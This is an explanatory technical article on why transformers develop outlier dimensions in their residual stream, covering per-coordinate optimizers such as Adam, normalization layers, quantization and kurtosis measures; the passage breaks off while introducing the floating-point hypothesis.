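# How optimizers and normalization layers create outlier dimensions in transformers

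## The residual stream, outlier dimensions and how they are measured

Outlier dimensions are coordinates in a transformer's internal activation vectors whose values are many times larger than those of the other coordinates. Most trained transformers have a few, and they are the same coordinates whatever the input text. There is no obvious reason in the architecture for any coordinate to stand out. A leading explanation is that the outliers come from Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to train transformers. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from all other directions. Some normalization layers may add to the effect. A rival explanation is that training produces the outliers because they serve a useful function in the network.

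Engineers care about what causes outlier dimensions because outliers make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. The cause also matters to interpretability researchers, who use a network's activations to work out what it computes and need to know whether single coordinates mean anything.

### The residual stream and its free choice of axes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width d is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

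What matters here is how a layer gets at the stream. It never picks out single coordinates. It multiplies the whole vector by a full matrix A to read, applies some nonlinear operation f, and multiplies by another full matrix B to write:

x → x + B f(A x)

This form covers both attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

A rotation can change every coordinate of a trained network's residual stream without changing its predictions, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Let R be any rotation of the d-dimensional space, meaning an orthogonal matrix, so RᵀR is the identity. We multiply the embedding by R, so that each token starts at Rx instead of x, and replace every writing matrix B with RB and every reading matrix A with ARᵀ. A layer then computes ARᵀRx = Ax, as before, and adds RBf(Ax) to the stream. The new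 stream is therefore R times the old one at every depth, and a final Rᵀ in the output matrix undoes the rotation just before the prediction.

The residual stream should therefore have no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that behaves differently from randomly chosen directions in the same space. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if the network represents something as a long vector in a random direction, each coordinate should carry about 1/√d of its length. With d = 1,280, a vector of length 50 puts about 1.4 on a typical coordinate. If a single coordinate carries the whole 50 on token after token, something in the model or its training has broken the symmetry.

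### Normalization layers

The argument so far leaves out one component. Before a layer reads the stream, most transformers pass the vector through a normalization layer, which brings it to a standard size. These are the variants that matter for outliers, with μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates, RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²) the root mean square, and ⊙ multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

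| Layer | Output | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β | d scales and d offsets |
| RMSNorm | γ ⊙ x/RMS(x) | d scales |
| Single-scale RMSNorm | α · x/RMS(x) | one scale |
| Scale-free RMSNorm | x/RMS(x) | none |

The entries of γ are the per-channel scales, one learned multiplier for each coordinate. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced LayerNorm. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) removed the mean subtraction and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model, with comparable accuracy.

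The rotation argument still holds when the vector is divided by its root mean square, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. It also holds with one shared multiplier α. Per-channel scales γ break it because they multiply different coordinates by different numbers. Subtracting the mean also breaks it because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this treats the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the rest.

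Both obstacles can be removed once a network is trained. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) merge the per-channel scales into the reading matrix that follows, and the mean subtraction into the embedding and the preceding writing matrices. The result is a scale-free RMSNorm network that computes the same function and can be rotated freely. *SliceGPT* then rotates the stream onto its principal components and deletes the least important ones, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same identity to run rotated models at 4 bits. The merging happens after training, so during training γ remains a separate set of d parameters, one for each stored axis.

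### First observations

Researchers trying to shrink models did the early work on outlier dimensions. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and several related models. They searched the learned scales and offsets of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer for coordinates where both values were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two of the 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Setting their 48 scales and offsets to zero raised the model's loss on held-out text from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen pairs of ordinary coordinates raised it to 2.31 on average.

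According to a footnote in that paper, two released versions of BERT-base with the same configuration, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, had outliers at different positions and with different signs. One would expect this if no coordinate is special before training and each training run settles on its own outlier coordinates.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues made outlier dimensions widely known with *LLM.int8()* (2022). They studied language models with up to 13 billion parameters, including models trained in three different software frameworks to rule out a bug as the cause. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 600% to 1,000%.

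They also reported that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens from 35% to 75%. The growth is smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count. Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model with only 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 with values above 6. Researchers can train a model of that size many times, which makes controlled experiments practical.

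### Massive activations and attention sinks

Two other phenomena often share a paragraph with outlier dimensions, and sometimes a name.

A massive activation is an extreme value that appears on only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values in a short input. These occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

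An attention sink is a token, not a number in the residual stream. Softmax forces a query's attention weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the query matches nothing in the text. In practice most of it goes to the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and showed that a token's position matters more than its content. Dropping the first tokens from Llama-2-13B's memory raised its perplexity to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens restored and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place.

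Massive activations and attention sinks usually fall on the same tokens, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that each can be suppressed alone without making the language model worse. Outlier dimensions stand further apart. They are large on most tokens, and they survive in models that have lost the other two. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, who call outlier dimensions "residual sinks", compared four recent open models:

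| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | yes | yes, coordinates 1806 and 1423 | yes, coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | weak | none prominent; largest value 38.5 | yes, coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | not on real tokens | no | yes |

Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention layers, and GPT-OSS has a learned substitute for the sink token. Both changes remove most of the need for real tokens to act as sinks, but neither removes the outlier dimension.

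Whether the same coordinate can be both an outlier dimension and a site of massive activations depends on the model. Sun, Chen and their co-authors applied a version of the Dettmers criterion to LLaMA2-7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively, none of which overlapped with the coordinates of the massive activations. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is clearly both. The two phenomena are therefore better distinguished by how many tokens they affect (nearly all for outlier dimensions, a handful for massive activations) than by which coordinates they occur in.

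The terminology is not yet standardized. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define massive activations as a small number of hidden channels with exceptionally large magnitudes, which also describes outlier dimensions. "Outlier feature" and "outlier channel" normally mean an outlier dimension.

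### What one large value does to quantization

Quantization means storing or computing numbers with few bits. Papers abbreviate the setting: W4A4 stands for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The most common method, absmax quantization, scales a group of numbers so that the largest one just fits the available range, and then rounds. For 8 bits, with whole numbers from −127 to 127, each value x becomes

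q = round(127 · x / largest absolute value)

and dividing q by the same factor, 127 / largest absolute value, gives an approximation of x. For 4 bits, 7 takes the place of 127.

Take five activations, four ordinary ones and an outlier of 50. The table gives the values after quantizing and scaling back.

| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, with the 50 handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.86 |
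| −1.2 | −1.18 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.34 |
| −0.7 | −0.79 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At 4 bits, the outlier increases the step between neighbouring levels to 50/7, or about 7.1. Anything smaller than half a step rounds to zero, including the four ordinary values. At 8 bits they stay nonzero, with errors of up to 13%, but an outlier of 500 would make them round to zero at 8 bits too.

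A separate scale for each token does not help much, because an outlier dimension is large on most tokens and so nearly every token's vector contains a large value. A separate scale for each coordinate would help, but a matrix product sums over the coordinates, so the scales no longer factor out of the sum. Dettmers and colleagues instead computed the outlier coordinates, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and everything else in 8. For their 13-billion-parameter model, plain absmax quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the quantized model a fifth its size. Separating the outliers brought it back to 12.45. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes another method, SmoothQuant, as shifting part of the difficulty from the activations into the weights by an equivalent rescaling. These methods all repair a trained model, and a training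 method that never produced outliers would make them unnecessary.

### Measures

The simplest way to measure outliers is to count what exceeds a chosen threshold. Dettmers and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because perplexity stopped degrading once they kept everything above it in 16 bits. Elhage and colleagues kept the threshold of 6 but dropped the other two conditions. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) uses a threshold of six standard deviations from the mean of the activation tensor, rather than a magnitude of 6. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) uses the size of parameters instead of activations, and also requires that disabling the coordinate reduce accuracy on a test task by at least five times the usual amount.

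With a fixed cut-off, the number of outliers also depends on the scale of the residual stream. If a network applies RMSNorm before every read from the stream, doubling its embedding and all the matrices that write to the stream doubles the stream's values. RMSNorm divides out the factor of two, so the network computes the same function, but more values now exceed 6.

Kurtosis avoids this because it does not depend on scale. Treat the d coordinates of one token's vector as a sample, with mean μ, and compute

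kurtosis = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Heavy tails produce a large kurtosis because the fourth power gives extreme values great weight. Elhage and colleagues average the per-token kurtosis over many tokens, and they expect a value of 3 if there is no privileged basis. The standard way to draw a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the vector to length one, so the direction's coordinates look like Gaussian draws. If the network represents each feature by a random direction, an activation vector is a sum of such directions, and its coordinates also look Gaussian because a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the activations of their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3 at every layer, while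 it was far higher without the rotation.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, as they note, because the features could be Gaussian along the axes too. Some papers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, take the average over tokens first. For each coordinate j they compute its root-mean-square size sⱼ over all tokens, and then

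neuron-RMS kurtosis = (1/d) Σ sⱼ⁴ / [(1/d) Σ sⱼ²]²

This equals 1 when all coordinates have the same size and approaches d when one dominates. They also use a max-median ratio, which is the largest absolute value in a token's vector divided by the median absolute value, usually averaged over tokens. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit.

For example, suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, of which 1,279 are +1 or −1 at random for each token and one is always 50. The mean of the coordinates is close enough to zero to ignore, so the kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. The mean fourth power is (1,279 + 6,250,000)/1,280, about 4,884. The mean square is (1,279 + 2,500)/1,280, about 2.95, and its square is 8.72. The kurtosis is therefore about 560. A random rotation spreads the 50 over all 1,280 axes, which leaves the vector's length unchanged but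 reduces its largest coordinate to about 6.

| Measure | Stored axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates above 6 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Per-token kurtosis | 560 | 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 557 | 0 |
| Neuron-RMS kurtosis | 560 | 1.9 |
| Max-median ratio | 50 | 5 |

The 1.9 is correct. After the rotation, the old outlier direction still contributes more to some coordinates than to others on every token, so the coordinates' average sizes remain somewhat unequal.

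In the stored axes, the two kinds of kurtosis agree here only because the outlier is in the same coordinate on every token. If the 50 moved to a random coordinate with each new token, the per-token kurtosis would still be 560, but the neuron-RMS kurtosis would fall to about 1, since all coordinates would have the same average size over many tokens. The reverse case matters more in practice. For example, 1,000 tokens might have Gaussian coordinates of size 1 and no outlier dimension, with a single massive activation of 2,000 on the first token. That activation raises the average per-token kurtosis only from 3 to about 4.3, but it raises the neuron-RMS kurtosis to about 735, because its square dominates the average for its coordinate.

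Figures from papers that use different measures cannot be compared directly. The same activations could have a kurtosis of 735 in one paper and 4.3 in another.

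## Why a per-coordinate optimizer can single out the stored axes

Since the architecture permits any rotation of the residual stream, something in training must depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is the obvious candidate, because some optimizers compute each weight's change separately.

### Five update rules

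Let θ be the weights, g the gradient of the loss at the current step and η the learning rate. Squares, square roots and divisions of vectors apply entry by entry. Muon and Shampoo work on one weight matrix at a time, so for them the gradient is a matrix G.

| Optimizer | Memory | Amount subtracted from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | m ← βm + g | η m |
| RMSProp | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | η g/(√v + ε) |
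| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |
| Muon | M ← βM + G, with singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ | η UVᵀ |
| Shampoo | P ← P + GGᵀ and N ← N + GᵀG | η P^(−1/4) G N^(−1/4) |

SGD with momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients. RMSProp keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by √v. Adam does both. Its two running averages start at zero, so at step t it corrects them by dividing the gradient average by 1 − β₁ᵗ and the squared-gradient average by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε is a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

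Dividing by √v makes the size of a step almost independent of the size of the gradient. If one weight's gradient is always 3 and another's is always 0.1, Adam moves both by η per step, while SGD moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second.

### What a rotation does to SGD and to Adam

Let θ be the vector of all the weights in a network, and let Q be a rotation of θ that does not change the loss, so that L(Qθ) = L(θ) for every θ. The rotation of the residual stream described earlier is such a Q, as long as the normalization layers have no per-channel scales and do not subtract the mean. It preserves the length of θ because multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal one preserves the sum of its squared entries.

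Differentiating both sides of L(Qθ) = L(θ) gives Qᵀ∇L(Qθ) = ∇L(θ), and therefore

∇L(Qθ) = Q∇L(θ)

The gradient at the rotated weights is the rotated gradient. If one SGD run starts at θ and another at Qθ, with the same data in the same order, then after one step the second run is at Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg), which is the first run's position rotated by Q. The same holds at every later step. It also holds with momentum, because a sum of rotated gradients is the rotated sum. SGD is therefore rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting point rotates the whole path.

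If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance within each matrix, every rotated version of a starting point is as likely as the original. Under SGD, the same is then true of the trained network. A long activation vector is therefore no more likely to lie along a stored axis than along any other direction, and its kurtosis should be near 3.

The proof fails for Adam because Adam squares each entry of the gradient. Rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring first and then rotating. The running average v in the rotated run is therefore not a rotated copy of the original v, so the rotated run does not remain a rotated copy of the original run.

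For example, the loss L(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotations don't change it. At the point (3, 0.1), its gradient is also (3, 0.1). On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so each entry of the step is η times g/(|g| + ε). This is almost exactly η times the sign of g, which makes the step almost exactly proportional to (1, 1).

In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (2.19, −2.05). Adam's step in those axes is proportional to (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes.

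| | Step taken in the original axes | Step taken in turned axes, then turned back |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 0.1) | (3, 0.1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The two columns use the same loss and starting point and differ only in the choice of axes. That choice changes Adam's direction by 45 degrees but doesn't change SGD's.

The effect weakens as ε grows. If ε is much larger than every entry of √v̂, all the denominators are nearly equal and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. The usual value of 10⁻⁸ is normally too small to matter.

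Adam's path still rotates by Q if Q only permutes coordinates or flips their signs, because reordering the coordinates commutes with squaring, and squaring removes signs. Adam therefore treats the set of stored axes as special, but it doesn't favor any particular axis in advance. This fits the two releases of BERT-base mentioned earlier, whose outliers had different positions and signs.

### Why Muon and Shampoo respect rotations

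Muon replaces the momentum matrix M = USVᵀ by UVᵀ, which sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. If a rotation R multiplies M from the left, then

RM = (RU)SVᵀ → (RU)Vᵀ = R(UVᵀ)

because RU still has orthonormal columns. A rotation from the right works the same way with V. The residual stream needs both cases, since a rotation of the stream multiplies writing matrices from the left and reading matrices from the right.

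In practice Muon approximates UVᵀ without computing the decomposition. It uses a few rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, a matrix polynomial whose terms have the form (MMᵀ)ᵏM. Replacing M by RM turns each term into R(MMᵀ)ᵏM, so the approximation is also equivariant for any number of rounds.

For Shampoo, rotating G to RG turns P into RPRᵀ and leaves N unchanged. The root of RPRᵀ is R times the root of P times Rᵀ, so the update is again multiplied by R.

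These proofs cover the textbook update rules, and practical versions can lose the symmetry. Developers usually apply Muon only to the hidden weight matrices and train the embedding and output layers with Adam. A model trained "with Muon" can therefore still have a per-coordinate optimizer on the embedding layer, where the residual stream begins. Some Muon variants also add a separate scale for each neuron, which breaks the symmetry. Muon's effect on outliers in practice is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

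### Sorting optimizers by the symmetry

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, turned this argument into a general test. Singh considers a loss that depends on two factor matrices Y and Z only through their product YZᵀ. Multiplying both on the right by the same rotation R doesn't change the loss, because YR(ZR)ᵀ = YZᵀ. This is a simpler version of the residual stream, where the matrices that write and the matrices that read share a space with no preferred axes.

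Any rule that applies one fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the gradient is not equivariant under rotation. If the gradient's only nonzero row is (x, 0), rotating by an angle α turns that row into (x cos α, x sin α), up to the direction of rotation. Equivariance then requires φ(x cos α) = φ(x) cos α, and since cos α takes every value from −1 to 1, φ must be linear. Adam's first step uses φ(x) = x/(|x| + ε), which is nonlinear.

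Singh showed that an update rule that uses only the current gradient G is equivariant exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix-valued function. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G. H can therefore depend on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, but not on how the rows lie relative to the stored axes. The result applies a 2021 theorem on equivariant functions. It does not cover rules with memory, so the paper gives separate proofs for momentum, Muon and Shampoo.

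Equivariance is quicker to check for optimizers that amount to steepest descent under some norm, meaning that they take whichever step of a given size in that norm lowers the loss fastest. Such an optimizer is equivariant if rotation preserves its norm. Muon's norm is the largest singular value, which rotation preserves. Idealized Adam's norm is the largest absolute entry, which rotation can change. For the gradient in the example above, it falls from 3 to 2.19 when the axes are turned.

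The symmetry also affects what a model learns. Singh ran nine optimizers on the task of recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements, so which one the model learns depends on the optimizer. The four equivariant optimizers (Muon, gradient descent, Shampoo and a version of Adam with a single v shared by all weights) had errors between 0.00 and 0.29 relative to the true matrix. The five per-coordinate optimizers had errors between 0.42 and 0.57, with Adam at 0.57.

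That split has exceptions. With larger matrices and a longer training run, sign descent with momentum, a per-coordinate method, recovered the matrix almost perfectly, and Shampoo with untuned damping did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Broken symmetry also explains only part of Adam's error. When Singh averaged v along each row, which restores the symmetry but still gives different rows different step sizes, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.461. Sharing a single v everywhere reduced it to 0.201. So about 30% of the gap between 0.570 and 0.201 came from the broken symmetry, and the rest came from the unequal step sizes.

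### Identical networks that Adam drives apart

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of transformers that start out computing the same function. An attention head scores how much one token should attend to another by xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ, where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Multiplying both matrices by the same rotation leaves every score unchanged. Singh applied such a rotation to each head in a copy of a small network, then trained the original and the copy on the same data. Singh also trained a control copy with random noise of size 10⁻⁷ added to its weights instead of a rotation, to show how far rounding errors alone would make two runs diverge.

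The networks had two layers, four heads per layer and width 64, and learned addition modulo 47 over 1,500 steps. They had no biases or query and key normalization, so the symmetry was exact. The table shows the difference between the two networks' outputs on held-out inputs, relative to the size of those outputs.

| Optimizer | Change to the copy | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
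| Adam | heads rotated | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam | noise | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD with momentum | heads rotated | 0.0000003 | 0.000020 |
| Adam with one shared v | heads rotated | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |
| Muon | heads rotated | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon | noise | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

On the first step, Adam separated the pair by about 10,000 times as much as the noise did. Numerical instability explains the large differences in the Muon rows, because noise alone pushed Muon's runs just as far apart. Adam with one shared v still adapts its step size to the gradients without breaking the symmetry here, so standard Adam breaks it by treating each weight separately.

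By the end of training under Adam, the products W_QᵀW_K of the two networks differed by 56% of their size, averaged over all heads. Rotating a head cannot change this product, so the networks had learned different attention patterns rather than the same solution in different coordinates. They still performed about equally well. In six such pairs, validation accuracy differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, and in a larger character-level language model, the two copies ended with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585.

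Lowering the learning rate does not remove the dependence on the axes either. In separate experiments, Singh filled in missing entries of satellite and aerial images and compared the solutions of Adam and gradient descent at progressively lower learning rates. The solution from Adam with one shared v kept getting closer to that of gradient descent, while the distance for ordinary Adam levelled off at 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates.

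These results show that the solution Adam reaches depends on the stored axes. They are indirect evidence about outliers, because the rotations act inside attention heads or between two factors, and the measurements are of weights and outputs rather than the sizes of residual-stream coordinates.

### Drift in directions that do not affect the loss

Two months earlier, *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) had described the same failure in terms of symmetry. If a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, the loss is flat along the path that the symmetry traces through weight space. The gradient has no component along a flat path, so a plain SGD step has none either. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which changes the step's direction so that part of it points along the flat path.

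In the earlier example, the loss ½(x² + y²) is constant along circles around the origin. At (3, 0.1), SGD steps straight towards the origin, while Adam's step of (1, 1) is tilted away from that direction. Adam's step has length 1.41, with components of 1.03 towards the origin and 0.97 along the circle. Nearly half of its squared length is movement along the circle, which doesn't change the loss to first order.

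Shirodkar proved general versions of this for symmetries that rescale neighbouring layers and for rotations of attention heads. SGD has no leakage. If an optimizer uses one multiplier per weight matrix, the leakage disappears when the paired matrices have equal multipliers. Adam uses a separate multiplier for each weight, so some leakage generally remains even then. A head of width 64 has 64 · 63/2 = 2,016 independent flat directions from rotations, and a residual stream of width 1,280 has 818,560 by the same count.

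Adding the same vector to every row of a model's output matrix shifts all its output scores equally, so the softmax probabilities don't change. In one experiment, a one-block transformer was trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. SGD left the component shared by all rows exactly at its starting size, while AdamW, the common version of Adam with separate weight decay, increased it by 19% over 8,000 steps.

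Shirodkar's paper states that Adam is equivariant only if the symmetry permutes coordinates. This is slightly too strict, because sign flips also work, as Shirodkar acknowledges later and as Singh's version of the condition allows. Another passage in the paper wrongly counts rescalings as harmless too. When such a symmetry doubles a weight, it halves the gradient. An equivariant step would have to double, but Adam's step stays about the same because it hardly depends on the gradient's size. The paper's own leakage result for rescalings agrees with this.

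The paper's main theorem concerns a modified Adam that splits each gradient into a part along the flat directions and a part perpendicular to them. It uses a single scale for each flat direction and adapts the perpendicular part in axes that move with the symmetry. The theorem assumes that the loss and the model's predictions do not change under a smooth group of symmetries, and that every symmetry except the identity changes every setting of the weights. The second assumption excludes some degenerate cases, such as a weight matrix of zeros. Under these conditions the modified optimizer is equivariant, and in the limit of small steps its path depends only on the function that the network computes. The paper applies the method to four symmetries of standard networks, but not to rotation of the residual stream.

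### From special axes to very large coordinates

An optimizer that depends on the stored axes breaks the symmetry between directions, so activations may behave differently along those axes than in random directions. This makes outlier dimensions possible but doesn't imply that they will form, because activations could differ in many ways, and their kurtosis could just as well fall below 3.

A naive reading of Adam's first step suggests that kurtosis should fall. If the weights form a single vector in the residual stream, such as one token's embedding, the first step changes every coordinate by plus or minus η. An update whose entries are all the same size has no outliers, and its kurtosis is about 1, the lowest possible value. Any explanation of outliers has to account for how thousands of such steps add up to a few enormous coordinates.

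Recent theory explains less about outlier dimensions than the titles suggest. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026) derives how long Adam takes to produce heavy tails in the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix of a small model network. Rotations do not change these eigenvalues, so they cannot show whether Adam favors the stored axes. The proof also assumes that Adam's separate scales for individual weights average out along the leading singular directions of W. That holds if those directions spread over many coordinates, but an outlier dimension is concentrated in one.

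He and colleagues attacked the question more directly by following kurtosis itself from one training step to the next. Suppose a step changes the activations X by a small amount Δ. For one coordinate, let a be the average of X² over all tokens, b the average of XΔ and c the average of Δ². The coordinate's mean square goes from a to a + 2b + c. The numerator of neuron-RMS kurtosis therefore changes from the average of a² over all coordinates to the average of

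(a + 2b + c)² = a² + 4ab + (2ac + 4b²) + 4bc + c²

Since Δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, 4ab is linear in the learning rate and 2ac + 4b² is quadratic. The linear term can have either sign, but the quadratic term is never negative, so He and colleagues expected the quadratic term to drive the growth.

They checked this in models with 130 million parameters, trained on code with β₁ = 0, which turns Adam into something close to RMSProp. In the standard architecture, the accumulated quadratic term did account for most of the numerator's rise. Three changes that lower kurtosis also shrank this term: a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001, an ε of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, and an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated basis. The quadratic term scales with the square of the learning rate, so it is negligible when the rate is small, which would explain why outliers need large steps.

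One weakness of this account is that a positive quadratic term raises the numerator of the kurtosis but can also raise the denominator. In the earlier example, 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 50 have a kurtosis of 560. An update that is uncorrelated with the existing activations and adds 1 to every coordinate's mean square has a positive quadratic term everywhere, yet it lowers the kurtosis to 313. For kurtosis to rise, the updates have to be concentrated in the coordinates that are already large, and the expansion does not explain why they would be. In their own architecture without standard normalization layers, He et al. found a large quadratic term, but a falling linear term and a growing denominator kept the kurtosis down.

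The other weakness is momentum. With β₁ restored to 0.9, close to how developers train transformers, the linear term dominated instead. This can happen when successive steps go in the same direction. For example, if a coordinate grows from 10 to 11 in ten equal steps, its fourth power rises by 4,641, of which the linear terms contribute 4,575 and the quadratic terms only 66. If the steps had random signs, the linear terms would largely cancel and the quadratic ones would still add up. So under ordinary Adam, the expansion mostly shows that successive updates push the large coordinates further out. It doesn't show whether the cause is the optimizer's scaling or a gradient that favours large values because they are useful to the network.

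Adam's dependence on the axes cannot be the whole explanation for the outliers, because it can persist under conditions that weaken them. In Singh's experiments, Adam still depended on the axes at very small learning rates, while in experiments by He and colleagues, a lower learning rate reduced the outliers.

He and colleagues derived one more relation that narrows down what a full theory would have to explain. Scale the activations of n tokens so that their mean square is 1. Then

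n²d · kurtosis + (sum of squared dot products between different coordinates) = (sum of squared dot products between tokens)

The sum on the right includes each token's product with itself. Rotation does not change this sum, because it preserves dot products between token vectors, but it can shift weight between the two terms on the left. If a network's token vectors become very similar, as often happens in deep transformers, the right side grows, so outliers or correlations between coordinates must grow on the left. In their experiments, much more of the increase went into outliers with Adam than with the version that runs in a rotated basis, even though the rotated version produced more similar token vectors. They concluded that current deep learning theory cannot predict this split from the architecture and optimizer.

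## Anthropic's 2023 experiments to rule out other causes

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know why the large values line up with single coordinates, and left open what the outliers represent. They looked for everything in a transformer and its training that depends on the choice of axes, removed the candidates other than Adam, and checked whether the outliers survived. They argued from these results that Adam was responsible, without changing the optimizer.

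### The baseline

Elhage and colleagues started with the 200-million-parameter model described earlier, which had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in total, and counted every coordinate that exceeded 6 at least once. The count grew with depth, and other thresholds gave similar results.

This is a lenient count, since a coordinate qualifies with just one extreme token, which could be one with a massive activation. Kurtosis averaged over tokens is less sensitive to a few unusual tokens. It was far above 3 in the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The later experiments all test for this contrast, heavy tails in one set of axes and none in a random set, to find out which conditions are necessary for it.

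### Replacing LayerNorm

LayerNorm was the obvious candidate because it is the one notable axis-dependent operation in a standard transformer's forward pass. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm instead. It performed as well as the baseline, so a difference in quality can't confound the comparison. Its activations had tails about as heavy as the baseline's, or slightly heavier.

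The outliers therefore don't need LayerNorm's dependence on the axes, though normalization may still contribute to them. He and colleagues read the study as claiming that normalization plays no role, and objected that removing it altogether shrinks the outliers even under Adam. The two results are compatible, because a layer that treats all directions alike can't select the stored axes but could still enlarge an asymmetry that comes from somewhere else. The size of the effect also varies between set-ups. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single shared scale cut kurtosis by about 40% in a model with 130 million parameters, though kurtosis stayed high. A later section covers these tests of normalization.

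### The floating-point hypothesis

The other possible cause was rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Alex Silverstein had speculated that this rounding makes the stored axes special. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. A network that has to keep large and small features in one vector might therefore do better by putting them in different coordinates.

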